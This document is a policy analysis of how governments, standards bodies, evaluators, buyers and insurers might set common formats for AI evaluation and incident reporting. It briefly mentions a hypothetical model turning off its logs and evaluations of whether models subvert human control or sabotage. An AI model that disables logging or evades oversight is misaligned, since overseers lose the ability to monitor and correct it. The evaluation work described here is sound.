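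The administration's formal testing programme is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and the White House had completed it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A shared government test would be a step towards common measurement, which the state laws don't provide. But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Evaluators and customers therefore can't copy the method, and outsiders can't tell whether it sets how many attempts a model gets.

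CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST formerly called CAISI, has no power to regulate. It can publish guidance and test models when developers agree. One federal proposal would make its tests compulsory before release, but the centre couldn't block a model that did badly, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore argues that the requirement would bind only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Even without the power to block a release, compulsory testing would be useful for common formats, because one organisation would run the same tests on every company's models.

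### Can anyone learn from documents they can't compare?

The main objection to the American approach is that a legal duty to disclose will produce more reports with different gaps. Even the detailed reports that three developers published voluntarily in spring 2025 omitted different things, and a law that accepts any system card containing the required summaries won't change that. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) goes further and says that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is fair about the frameworks but too harsh about the transparency reports, in which large developers have to summarise results.

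Defenders can reply that the laws already improve on voluntary reporting, under which a large developer could quietly stop publishing. Because the laws fix the topics, readers can also see where an answer is thin. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Varied documents that companies must write honestly are better than a common form they are free to fill in misleadingly.

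They can also say that variety is useful while nobody knows the best method. If Heron's maker reports the result of every attempt and Plover's maker reports only a total, readers will soon see which is more helpful. A regulator can then require that format of everyone and point to a working example.

This reply depends on some developer volunteering the useful detail. Nearly all the public results that *Evaluation Cards* checked lacked at least one basic setting. A government institute showed that the token budget matters by running its own tests at several budgets. Company disclosures of the kind SB 53 requires wouldn't have shown this. To learn which safety practices work, a legislature also has to compare outcomes between companies, and it can't do that if they measure the outcomes differently. The evidence from these laws may therefore be more useful for exposing bad companies than for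 working out what a good form would contain.

Cyber incident reporting is another reason to doubt that agreed definitions will emerge on their own. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later the "critical" incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

The trust-but-verify position is still persuasive on methods, but it doesn't justify leaving out a few basic facts about each test. A law could require every developer to state the number of attempts, the token budget and whether the safeguards were on, while letting the developer choose the test. Companies already know these things, so reporting them would take little work, and people writing later rules would have better evidence to use.

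### Whether one state can set a national form

Whatever its fines, a state's disclosure law can benefit readers elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a document to satisfy California, anyone can use it, and few companies would write a different system card for Texas. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

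Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the laws cover largely the same topics but differ on audits and deadlines. A developer has 15 days to report most critical incidents to California and 72 hours to report them to New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that a wider set of state and international frameworks also have much the same elements but different reporting timelines.

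The four incident items are a small precedent for a national form. California enacted them in September 2025, and New York copied them when it amended its law six months later, so nobody had to persuade each developer separately. If New York's office wrote a good evaluation annex, other states could copy that too, and developers would have an incentive to support this because they would prefer one annex to several.

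Confidential reports are harder to share between states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. States that read each other's reports would have a practical reason to ask for the same fields.

The federal government could undo much of this. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 made a "minimally burdensome" national standard federal policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to act. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

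Congress has several proposals to consider, including ones published by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep the companies' own frameworks but make them meet minimum federal standards. A regulator would revise those standards on a fixed cycle, with companies advising on them but not writing them. Developers would have to explain how they test for each type of risk and why those tests are sufficient, and define their danger thresholds in terms of the model's behaviour or test results. The regulator would publish all the frameworks in a public catalogue, and every three months developers would file confidential figures on how far they had automated AI research.

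Under that proposal, a developer that met the federal rules would also satisfy any state rule that was equivalent or weaker, but would still have to follow a stricter one. New York could then keep a more demanding evaluation form, and companies would probably use it nationwide. If Congress instead barred the states from regulating frontier models and set no form of its own, developers could go back to choosing what to report.

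## The case for standards bodies and international organisations

Congress or New York's AI office can require a form only from developers that do business in the United States. Heron's maker sells in dozens of countries, and each could write its own form. Supporters of standards bodies and international organisations want one such body to write a single form, which governments would then make binding in their own markets.

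Many experts on the subject already work together in standards bodies and international organisations. The expert group behind the OECD's incident framework had co-chairs from the European Commission, NIST and the American AI Safety Institute, and its contributors included Microsoft, IBM and privacy campaigners. Few legislatures could assemble such a group. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format before they set up their own reporting schemes, because reconciling the schemes later would be costly. EU members took more than three years to agree on common templates for cyber incidents, which supports this argument.

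These bodies can also revise a form without a parliament's approval. The OECD launched a reporting form for AI companies in February 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard published by a committee is voluntary until someone with legal or commercial power attaches a consequence to following or ignoring it.

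In the EU, that consequence is usually a presumption of conformity. The European Commission first requests a standard from a recognised European body. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

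A company may still use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. Plover's maker would lose $3 million a year by adopting its rival's format. If defending its own format to a regulator cost more than that, the company would switch, even though no law required it to.

One AI standard, EN 18286, has now been through the whole process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the AI Act. It covers the quality management system that AI providers need, mainly for high-risk uses. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so a reader couldn't use it to find out how many attempts Heron had.

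Lawmakers can also cite an outside document in a statute, much as California allows a federal guidance document to replace its own incident rules. Or they can write a vague duty, such as the AI Act's requirement for "standardised protocols", and leave regulators to interpret it using standards. If most government institutes tested models the same way, a developer that used a cruder method would have to explain why.

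Buyers can push a company to follow a standard by demanding a certificate before they sign a contract. An auditor issues the certificate after checking the company against the standard. Companies can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 AI management standard from the two main international standards bodies. Like the European standard, it covers a company's procedures and doesn't make test scores comparable between companies.

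### One incident in the OECD and ETSI formats

The OECD framework and a record from ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, show how a text can pass from one organisation to another. Perset and colleagues drew on four sources for the OECD criteria, including a portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 criteria appear in at least three of those sources, and the other 19 fill gaps. Some answers are free text, while others come from a fixed list so that readers can count them. Countries can make more of the criteria mandatory.

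In March 2026 ETSI turned the framework into a technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026). It defines a short directory entry that anyone with a collection of incident reports can publish, giving the collection's name, address, contact and terms of access. It doesn't describe the incidents themselves, and there is no central registry. ETSI found that outside collectors, governments and AI companies wanted different things from incident data, so it chose to connect their collections rather than force them into one database.

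ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the incident record, which has a field for each of the 29 OECD criteria and one for the version of the specification. The version field is useful because software can then identify which edition of the form it is reading.

Suppose an electricity company uses Heron to write switching instructions for its engineers. One instruction is wrong, an engineer follows it without checking, and a city loses power for two days. Three people die. The company reports the incident in the OECD format, and a government agency converts the report into an ETSI record.

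| Item | OECD answer | ETSI record | Does the answer carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, description, supporting material and details of the reporter | Required | Required | Yes |
| Date, country, Heron's version and Heron's maker | Optional | Optional | Yes, if the company gave them |
| How Heron was involved | "Contributing factor" and "human error" | Same options | Yes in the written specification, but the schema takes only one |
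| Severity | "Disaster" | No such option | Only as free text |
| Type of harm | "Physical" and "public interest/critical infrastructure" | "Public interest" and "critical infrastructure" are separate options | Partly, because someone has to choose |
| Heron's task | "Content generation" | No such option | Only as free text |
| Heron's autonomy | "Low-action autonomy (human-in-the-loop)" | Same option | Yes |
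| Version of the form | No field | Required | The agency has to add it |

The fields match almost perfectly, but some of the answer options differ. ETSI's severity list omits "disaster" and includes "incident" twice, which looks like a copying error. An analyst who searched ETSI records for the most serious grade on the list would miss a blackout that killed three people.

The schema, which software would use to check each record, has more serious problems. It omits the free-text options, so reports can't record "disaster" or "content generation". It accepts only one value in fields where the written specification allows several. It is also missing commas and closing quotation marks, so software can't parse it as published, and two of its web addresses still contain the placeholder "tbd". ETSI can fix these errors in a new version, but nobody could have tested the published schema on real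 reports.

Neither format has a field for which safeguard failed, so that information has to go in the description, where it is hard to count. Both require a type of harm, which is awkward for an event like Heron turning off its logs, when nobody was hurt.

Even so, the OECD's criteria have spread quickly, and no government had to impose them on the others. The OECD published them in early 2025, ETSI adopted them a year later, and the Commission wanted its template for high-risk systems to align with them.

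### Who filed under the Hiroshima framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Organisations use the OECD's form, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, to explain how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first version had 39 questions on matters such as risk assessment, security and incident management.

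The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD lists another 35 published between 2 October and 19 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school filed in both rounds. Neither list includes Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The framework is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that have signed up to its AI principles.

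More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Fewer than half had filed by late November, and those that hadn't, including Amazon and Mistral, faced no penalty for breaking the pledge.

The first round's answers are hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Companies described their red-team programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Many didn't make clear whether a practice was already in use or only planned.

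Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions for this. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without saying how it does X. A third of the reports also relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change later. Large developers under intense scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed readers to their system cards instead. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also attributes some of the wide variation to the form's lack of structure.

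The form was partly kept loose on purpose, so that a phone company and a model developer could both use it. But a company with good practices gains little from filing if readers can't tell its report from a weaker one. Bogen and colleagues also suspect that companies may resist a form that makes reports easier to compare if it would expose gaps in their practices. Plover's maker would have the same worry. A proposal by researchers at the University of Tokyo to rank or score the reports drew objections.

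The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, and gives each the questions most relevant to its role. This should keep a school and a frontier developer from having to interpret the same question, but it won't make the answers more reliable, because the OECD doesn't review or verify them before publishing them.

The framework may have helped the companies that reported under it more than the people who read their reports. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report could help a company find gaps in its policies and settle who was responsible for what. That would do little to help a hospital choose between Heron and Plover.

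### Shared guidance on testing

A common format for evaluations requires agreement on how to run them, and government institutes have made some progress on that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the EU. Its members first published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they didn't, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In July 2026 they published their first full guidance, written for outside evaluators.

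Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions. They should also record the model version, the exact version of the test code, every setting, the number of attempts and how they combined the results. An evaluator who followed this advice would have stated that Heron had ten attempts and Plover one.

The Network also gives figures for applying the rule that evaluators shouldn't tune and score on the same questions. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five test items, tuning the prompts on 70% to 80% of the items, and taking the final score only from the remaining 20% to 30%.

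The guidance mostly leaves out agent tests, such as Heron's hacking test, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to agents. It also leaves out red-team tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. The omitted topics include much of what people most want to know about a dangerous model. The guidance has no template or schema, so two evaluators could record all the recommended details and still store them differently.

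The Network built on a NIST draft about benchmark tests. To speed up other standards, NIST began writing "zero drafts" in 2025, which are early texts that standards bodies can take over and develop. They cover subjects including AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets. ISO and IEC published guidelines on testing AI-based systems in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and their joint AI committee has since been working on newer testing standards. All of these texts are voluntary.

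### The European committees' missed deadlines

The European committee's work most clearly has legal consequences, but it has been late. The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, due by April 2025, according to a timetable published by the Council of the EU. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, and the committee then projected delivery in the second half of that year. The first standard arrived 15 months after the original deadline.

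The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the bodies writing them and the difficulty of reaching consensus among so many participants. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary.

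In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and it cited late standards in the preamble. When a legislature relies on a standards committee for the details, the committee's delays can also delay the law.

None of this work would give Heron's maker a standard form for its test results. The European Commission's request covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first. The delay is reasonable while testing methods are changing, but it means Europe's strongest method of making a standard binding doesn't yet apply to frontier models.

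### Whether industry controls the committees

Companies can pay experts to attend years of meetings, which most charities can't afford. Critics therefore worry that legislators are handing decisions about safety to the firms they want to regulate. This is hard to check in JTC 21 because the public can't see who argued for a weaker requirement or which company employed them. The Commission told a complainant that participants receive the minutes and the list of attendees, but that data protection and copyright prevent wider release of the minutes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency.

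The committee has a task group to bring in people from outside industry. The task group reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which keeps trade unions and others informed about drafts. Groups that hear about a draft late have little chance of changing it, so the newsletter helps with one of the disadvantages that Büthe and Mattli identified, but it doesn't give a union the staff to rewrite a technical annex.

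Defenders can also reply that regulators depend on industry's knowledge too, and that the Commission reviews a European standard before giving it legal effect. If the standard is poor, the Commission can refuse to give it that effect or write common specifications itself. This is a better safeguard than the OECD and ETSI texts have, though using it would lengthen an already embarrassing delay.

Bodies that work quickly can produce weaker formats. ETSI produced its incident record quickly and published a schema that doesn't work. The OECD got companies to file within months by asking questions that were easy to answer vaguely. JTC 21 took more than three years over its first standard, but a company that follows it gains legal protection in 27 countries.

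### The powers these bodies have to borrow

Of the six powers, standards bodies are strongest at specifying and revising a form. Neither the OECD nor ETSI can fine developers or require them to report. As a result, the OECD's published list includes only companies that chose to file.

Verification is also weak, though it varies more from body to body. The OECD publishes what it receives. A certification auditor can check a company's procedures against a standard, and the government institutes in the Network can rerun a test if the developer gives them access. But the Network's guidance doesn't oblige a developer to grant that access or hand over its logs.

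Some critics conclude that voluntary international work should give way to law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, welcomed the Hiroshima reports in 2025 but urged the G7 to turn the principles behind them into enforceable rules (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*). Standards bodies could still write the form under such rules. A law can supply the reach and penalties that voluntary work lacks, but lawmakers would still need someone to decide what a field for "number of attempts" should contain.

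The arrangement is already available for frontier models in Europe. The Commission could ask CEN and CENELEC or ETSI for a standard record of evaluation results, based on the Network's list of what to document. Plover's maker would then have to adopt the record or justify its own to an office that can fine it 3% of its turnover. Judging by the committee's record so far, the standard might take three years, and the tests it described could be out of date by then. A standard that specified only the record's fields, and not the tests, would probably be quicker to write and stay current for longer.

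## The case for evaluators, buyers and insurers setting the format

Researchers have already built a usable format for evaluation results, and software for it, without waiting for a law or a European standard. Supporters of this route hope that developers will adopt good tools to save work. If that isn't enough, evaluators, customers and insurers can refuse to deal with a developer that won't supply its records in a set format.

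In the earlier example of ten developers, five had to commit to a common format before any of the others would follow. If software cut everyone's switching costs by 90%, even the largest developers would pay only $750,000 to switch. They would gain $1 million for each other adopter, so one committed developer would be enough to bring in the other nine.

Even with cheap software, Plover's maker would lose $3 million a year by adopting its rival's format, so somebody would have to threaten it with a bigger loss to make it switch.

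### From a test log to a shared record

Each record in *Every Eval Ever* has five blocks and describes one run of a test. Suppose Heron's developer runs its hacking test in Inspect AI, a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, and submits the log. Plover's developer submits nothing, so a volunteer copies Plover's score from a PDF.

| Block | Heron's record | Plover's record |
|---|---|---|
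| Source: who ran the test, and where the result came from | The developer, from its own run | The developer, from a document |
| Model: its name, and how the tester reached it | Name and hosting platform | Name only |
| Settings: temperature, number of samples and so on | Ten samples per task | Missing, and marked as missing |
| Results: the score, its range and whether higher is better | 61 | 46 |
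| Individual answers (optional) | Every attempt, with the tools used | None |

A converter fills in most of Heron's record by matching the entries in the log to the schema's fields. If the log contains individual answers, the converter writes them to a second file. Converters exist for Inspect AI and two other widely used programs, and volunteers have written more. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and that each value is of the right type. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can alter it. They publish corrections separately, and if two organisations report different scores for the same model, both scores stay.

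Plover's record also passes the validator, because the schema has few required fields. The designers chose this because a stricter schema would have shut out most existing results. This makes the collection large, but a developer can comply fully and still hide how many attempts it made.

The designers took comments from about 150 people, including benchmark creators and governance experts. They added a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. These criteria keep the form practical, but they also keep even important details out of the main schema until somebody starts recording them.

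### What STREAM and audit cards add

A full list of settings doesn't tell a reader whether a score is alarming. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard that Reed and colleagues used to mark three companies' reports, covers that for chemical and biological tests. Its creators consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The standard asks for:

- the threat that the test relates to, and what score would cause concern
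- how the testers built and graded the test
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- the model's score and its uncertainty
- the scores of human experts, or another baseline
- the developer's conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it

It comes with "gold standard" examples and a three-page template, which a developer that already has the information could fill in with little effort. But it doesn't specify which test to use, so two companies could both follow it and publish scores on different virology exams.

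Neither form includes much about the testers themselves. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. At each step, the auditors state their reasons, assumptions and limitations. Heron's audit card might disclose that the testers had two weeks, could access the model only with its safeguards on, and hoped for more work from the same company.

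Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each item. Thirteen gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a report that says it had no outside review and explains why can get full marks for review. Average scores for four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so even one company didn't have a consistent format.

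### Who has adopted the forms

By May 2026, *Every Eval Ever* had received more than a hundred data contributions. The paper's authors include people from IBM, Cisco, Hugging Face and Meta's research laboratory, alongside many academics, but none lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer. Contributors can earn co-authorship, which is a good incentive for researchers but a weak one for large AI companies.

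The collection does let buyers make comparisons they couldn't easily make before. On one benchmark, two agent programs running GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy, but one was cheaper and faster. If customers come to rely on comparisons like this, developers will have a reason to complete their own entries.

The best-documented users of STREAM are outsiders who use it to assess other people's reports. Reed and colleagues examined three reports published before the standard, so the gaps in them aren't evidence that companies rejected it. Still, there is little sign that frontier developers publish in any of these formats. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. She worries that people are talking about auditing before there is anything definite to audit.

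### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator working inside a company can ask for the missing details in person. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum letter with more than a hundred signatories, states that such an evaluator should have full editorial control, the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, and no payment that depends on its findings. The letter calls for conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, and offers the forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example.

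Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR staff had been working at Anthropic since August on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

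OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them set out their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | The equivalent of 2.5 people for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
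| Subject | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit on publishing | None stated in METR's redaction summary | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
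| Can the evaluator describe the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other two assessors have different tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

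OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, and will report what OpenAI refuses. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get the unredacted report.

The terms these evaluators have described cover access and publication, and largely leave the form of the results to each evaluator. The main exception is Transluce's promise to document its working conditions under AEF-1. Like an audit card, that would help readers judge how independent the work was, but it wouldn't put the results in a common format.

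Bot Mutiny reports that METR, working at Anthropic, measured progress on the company's own version of a public index of AI capabilities and found scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons for the difference are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. An evaluator at a rival company, using that company's index, would produce a third figure that nobody could compare with these two.

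Redaction makes it even harder to check such figures. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four set criteria, including their scope and the reasons given. If every evaluator used the same criteria, readers could at least compare how much each company had held back.

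Evaluators can still disagree with their hosts in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) notes that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions.

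The best evidence that evaluators could spread a format is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A government would have needed a strong statute to get that access from four rivals in the same month. METR could ask every company to report the number of attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards in the same fields, and the companies would have little reason to refuse such small details after granting so much access.

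Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of this access useful. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a similar point about METR's access to Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### A clearing house and jointly signed results

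The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. It would then assign an auditor to each audit, so companies would no longer choose their own.

The proposal is mainly about auditors' independence, but it could also do much to standardize formats. A clearing house that accredits auditors could require them all to file results in one schema. Auditors who get their jobs from the clearing house could also insist on seeing the log of every attempt without fearing for their income. But the plan needs Congress to act, and because the fees are optional, Plover's maker could stay out.

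A developer and an outside evaluator could also sign a single record of a benchmark result. Both would vouch for the model version, settings and score, and the record would show any disagreement. This would take little effort and would have settled the Heron and Plover problem if the record had a compulsory field for attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards this in August 2025, when they tested each other's models, but each published its own report on tests it had chosen itself.

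### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large customer can cost a developer money, which an evaluator can't. Suppose Plover's maker earns a profit of $40,000 a year from each hospital it supplies, and adopting a common format would cost it $3 million. One hospital that demands the format has no influence, because the company would rather lose $40,000 than $3 million. But if 76 hospitals make the same demand through one purchasing group, the company stands to lose just over $3 million a year and should give in.

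Governments are the most obvious large buyers. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain certain documents from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to produce a card, but a card can omit the number of attempts. A contract clause requiring an *Every Eval Ever* record with specified fields filled in would be more useful, and an agency could add one without waiting for Congress.

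Insurers have a direct interest in knowing which systems are likely to fail, and they already make every applicant answer the same questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder Rajiv Dattani signed the evaluators' letter, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It links insurance to an audit against that standard, which gives a company that wants cover a reason to keep records in the form the auditor expects.

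So far, insurers have also been able to exclude AI risks instead of gathering evidence about them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers that accept the risk will normally cap their payouts. With a $50 million cap, an insurer loses the same amount whether a failure costs $50 million or $50 billion, so it will ask detailed questions about chatbots that give bad refunds but may ask very few about catastrophes.

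Investors face a similar problem. US securities rules require listed companies to describe their material risks, and a rule adopted in 2023 gave them four business days to report a cyber incident once they judged it material. Companies meet these duties with paragraphs written by lawyers, which have no fields for elicitation or token budgets, so investors who want such details have to ask for them separately.

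### The precedent of car crash ratings

The Federation of American Scientists compares AI with cars, where credible crash tests depend on independent testers. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-testing programme, is probably the best example of a voluntary format that companies came to accept. It published its first ratings in 1997, with backing from the British and Swedish governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups. The law already required every new car to pass minimum crash tests. Euro NCAP ran harder tests and reported the results as star ratings that buyers could understand.

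Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars for occupant protection, but a Volvo did within months. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover soon stopped making it without a ban.

The star ratings also predicted safety in real crashes. In 2010, Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with Swedish crash records. They found that people in five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of injury and a 68% lower risk of death than people in two-star cars, though the estimate for deaths was very uncertain. The study can't show how much of the improvement in safety the ratings caused, because the law and the technology were changing too.

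AI evaluators can't yet make that kind of check, because there have been too few catastrophes to compare with the test scores. They also lack Euro NCAP's greatest advantage, the ability to buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the manufacturer's permission. Anyone can pay to use a released AI model, and several organisations publish ratings based on that access. But a tester needs the developer's consent to switch off the safeguards, read the raw reasoning or try a model that isn't on sale.

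Euro NCAP's public backing also matters. Its founders didn't need the consent of the companies they rated to continue, and they could keep making the tests harder. The drawback was that five-star ratings from different years don't mean the same thing.

### What the market can and can't supply

The people who write these forms can decide what goes in them, and they set and revise them faster than any legislature or standards committee. Embedded evaluators can also verify claims better than most regulators can, because they can read internal logs and question the staff who ran the tests.

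Outsiders' ability to examine a model and penalize its developer depends on whether the model has customers. Customers can cancel orders for a released model, but a model that a company uses only internally has no customers. Evaluators can examine such a model only if the company invites them. If the company then refuses to hand over evidence, the evaluators can say so publicly or withdraw, and their withdrawal may suit the company.

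Critics think this dependence makes the whole approach unreliable. A firm can decline to take part or choose an assessor likely to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a company a favourable report partly because he wants to be invited back. The concern is plausible given a report, relayed by Mowshowitz, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

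Supporters can reply that a common form makes a friendly assessor easier to spot. If Plover's maker hires one that allows only a single attempt, and the record has to show this, a rival or a journalist can point it out. Evaluators could also agree to refuse any job without a minimum record. A developer would then have to choose between using the common form and hiring a little-known assessor. The evaluators who signed the September letter are already close to such an agreement on access and independence, and could add a list of required fields to it.

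This works well for companies that want a respected evaluator's name on their reports. It doesn't work on a company content to have no evaluator, since customers often don't treat silence as bad news. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A mandate would stop Plover's maker from declining an audit, but the company could still look for a lenient auditor unless someone else chose the auditor.

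## The case for waiting, and the test that safety cases pose

Some developers and researchers think it would be a mistake to compel any common format now, whoever writes it. Most of them want companies to disclose more, but they think testing methods change too quickly for a fixed format.

Anthropic has argued this for years. In a comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) wanted companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results in the near term, and agencies such as NIST to develop industry-wide standards in the long term. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called rigid government standards counterproductive because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in this view, but it also has some evidence for it from rules it wrote for itself.

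Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, began in September 2023 with detailed rules for testing. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a review of how well it followed them in the first year. One rule required tests every three months, but staff finished one round three days late because they were still improving the elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Another rule specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works alone, and staff replaced them with tasks they thought better. A third required a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale, which the company found it couldn't predict with confidence.

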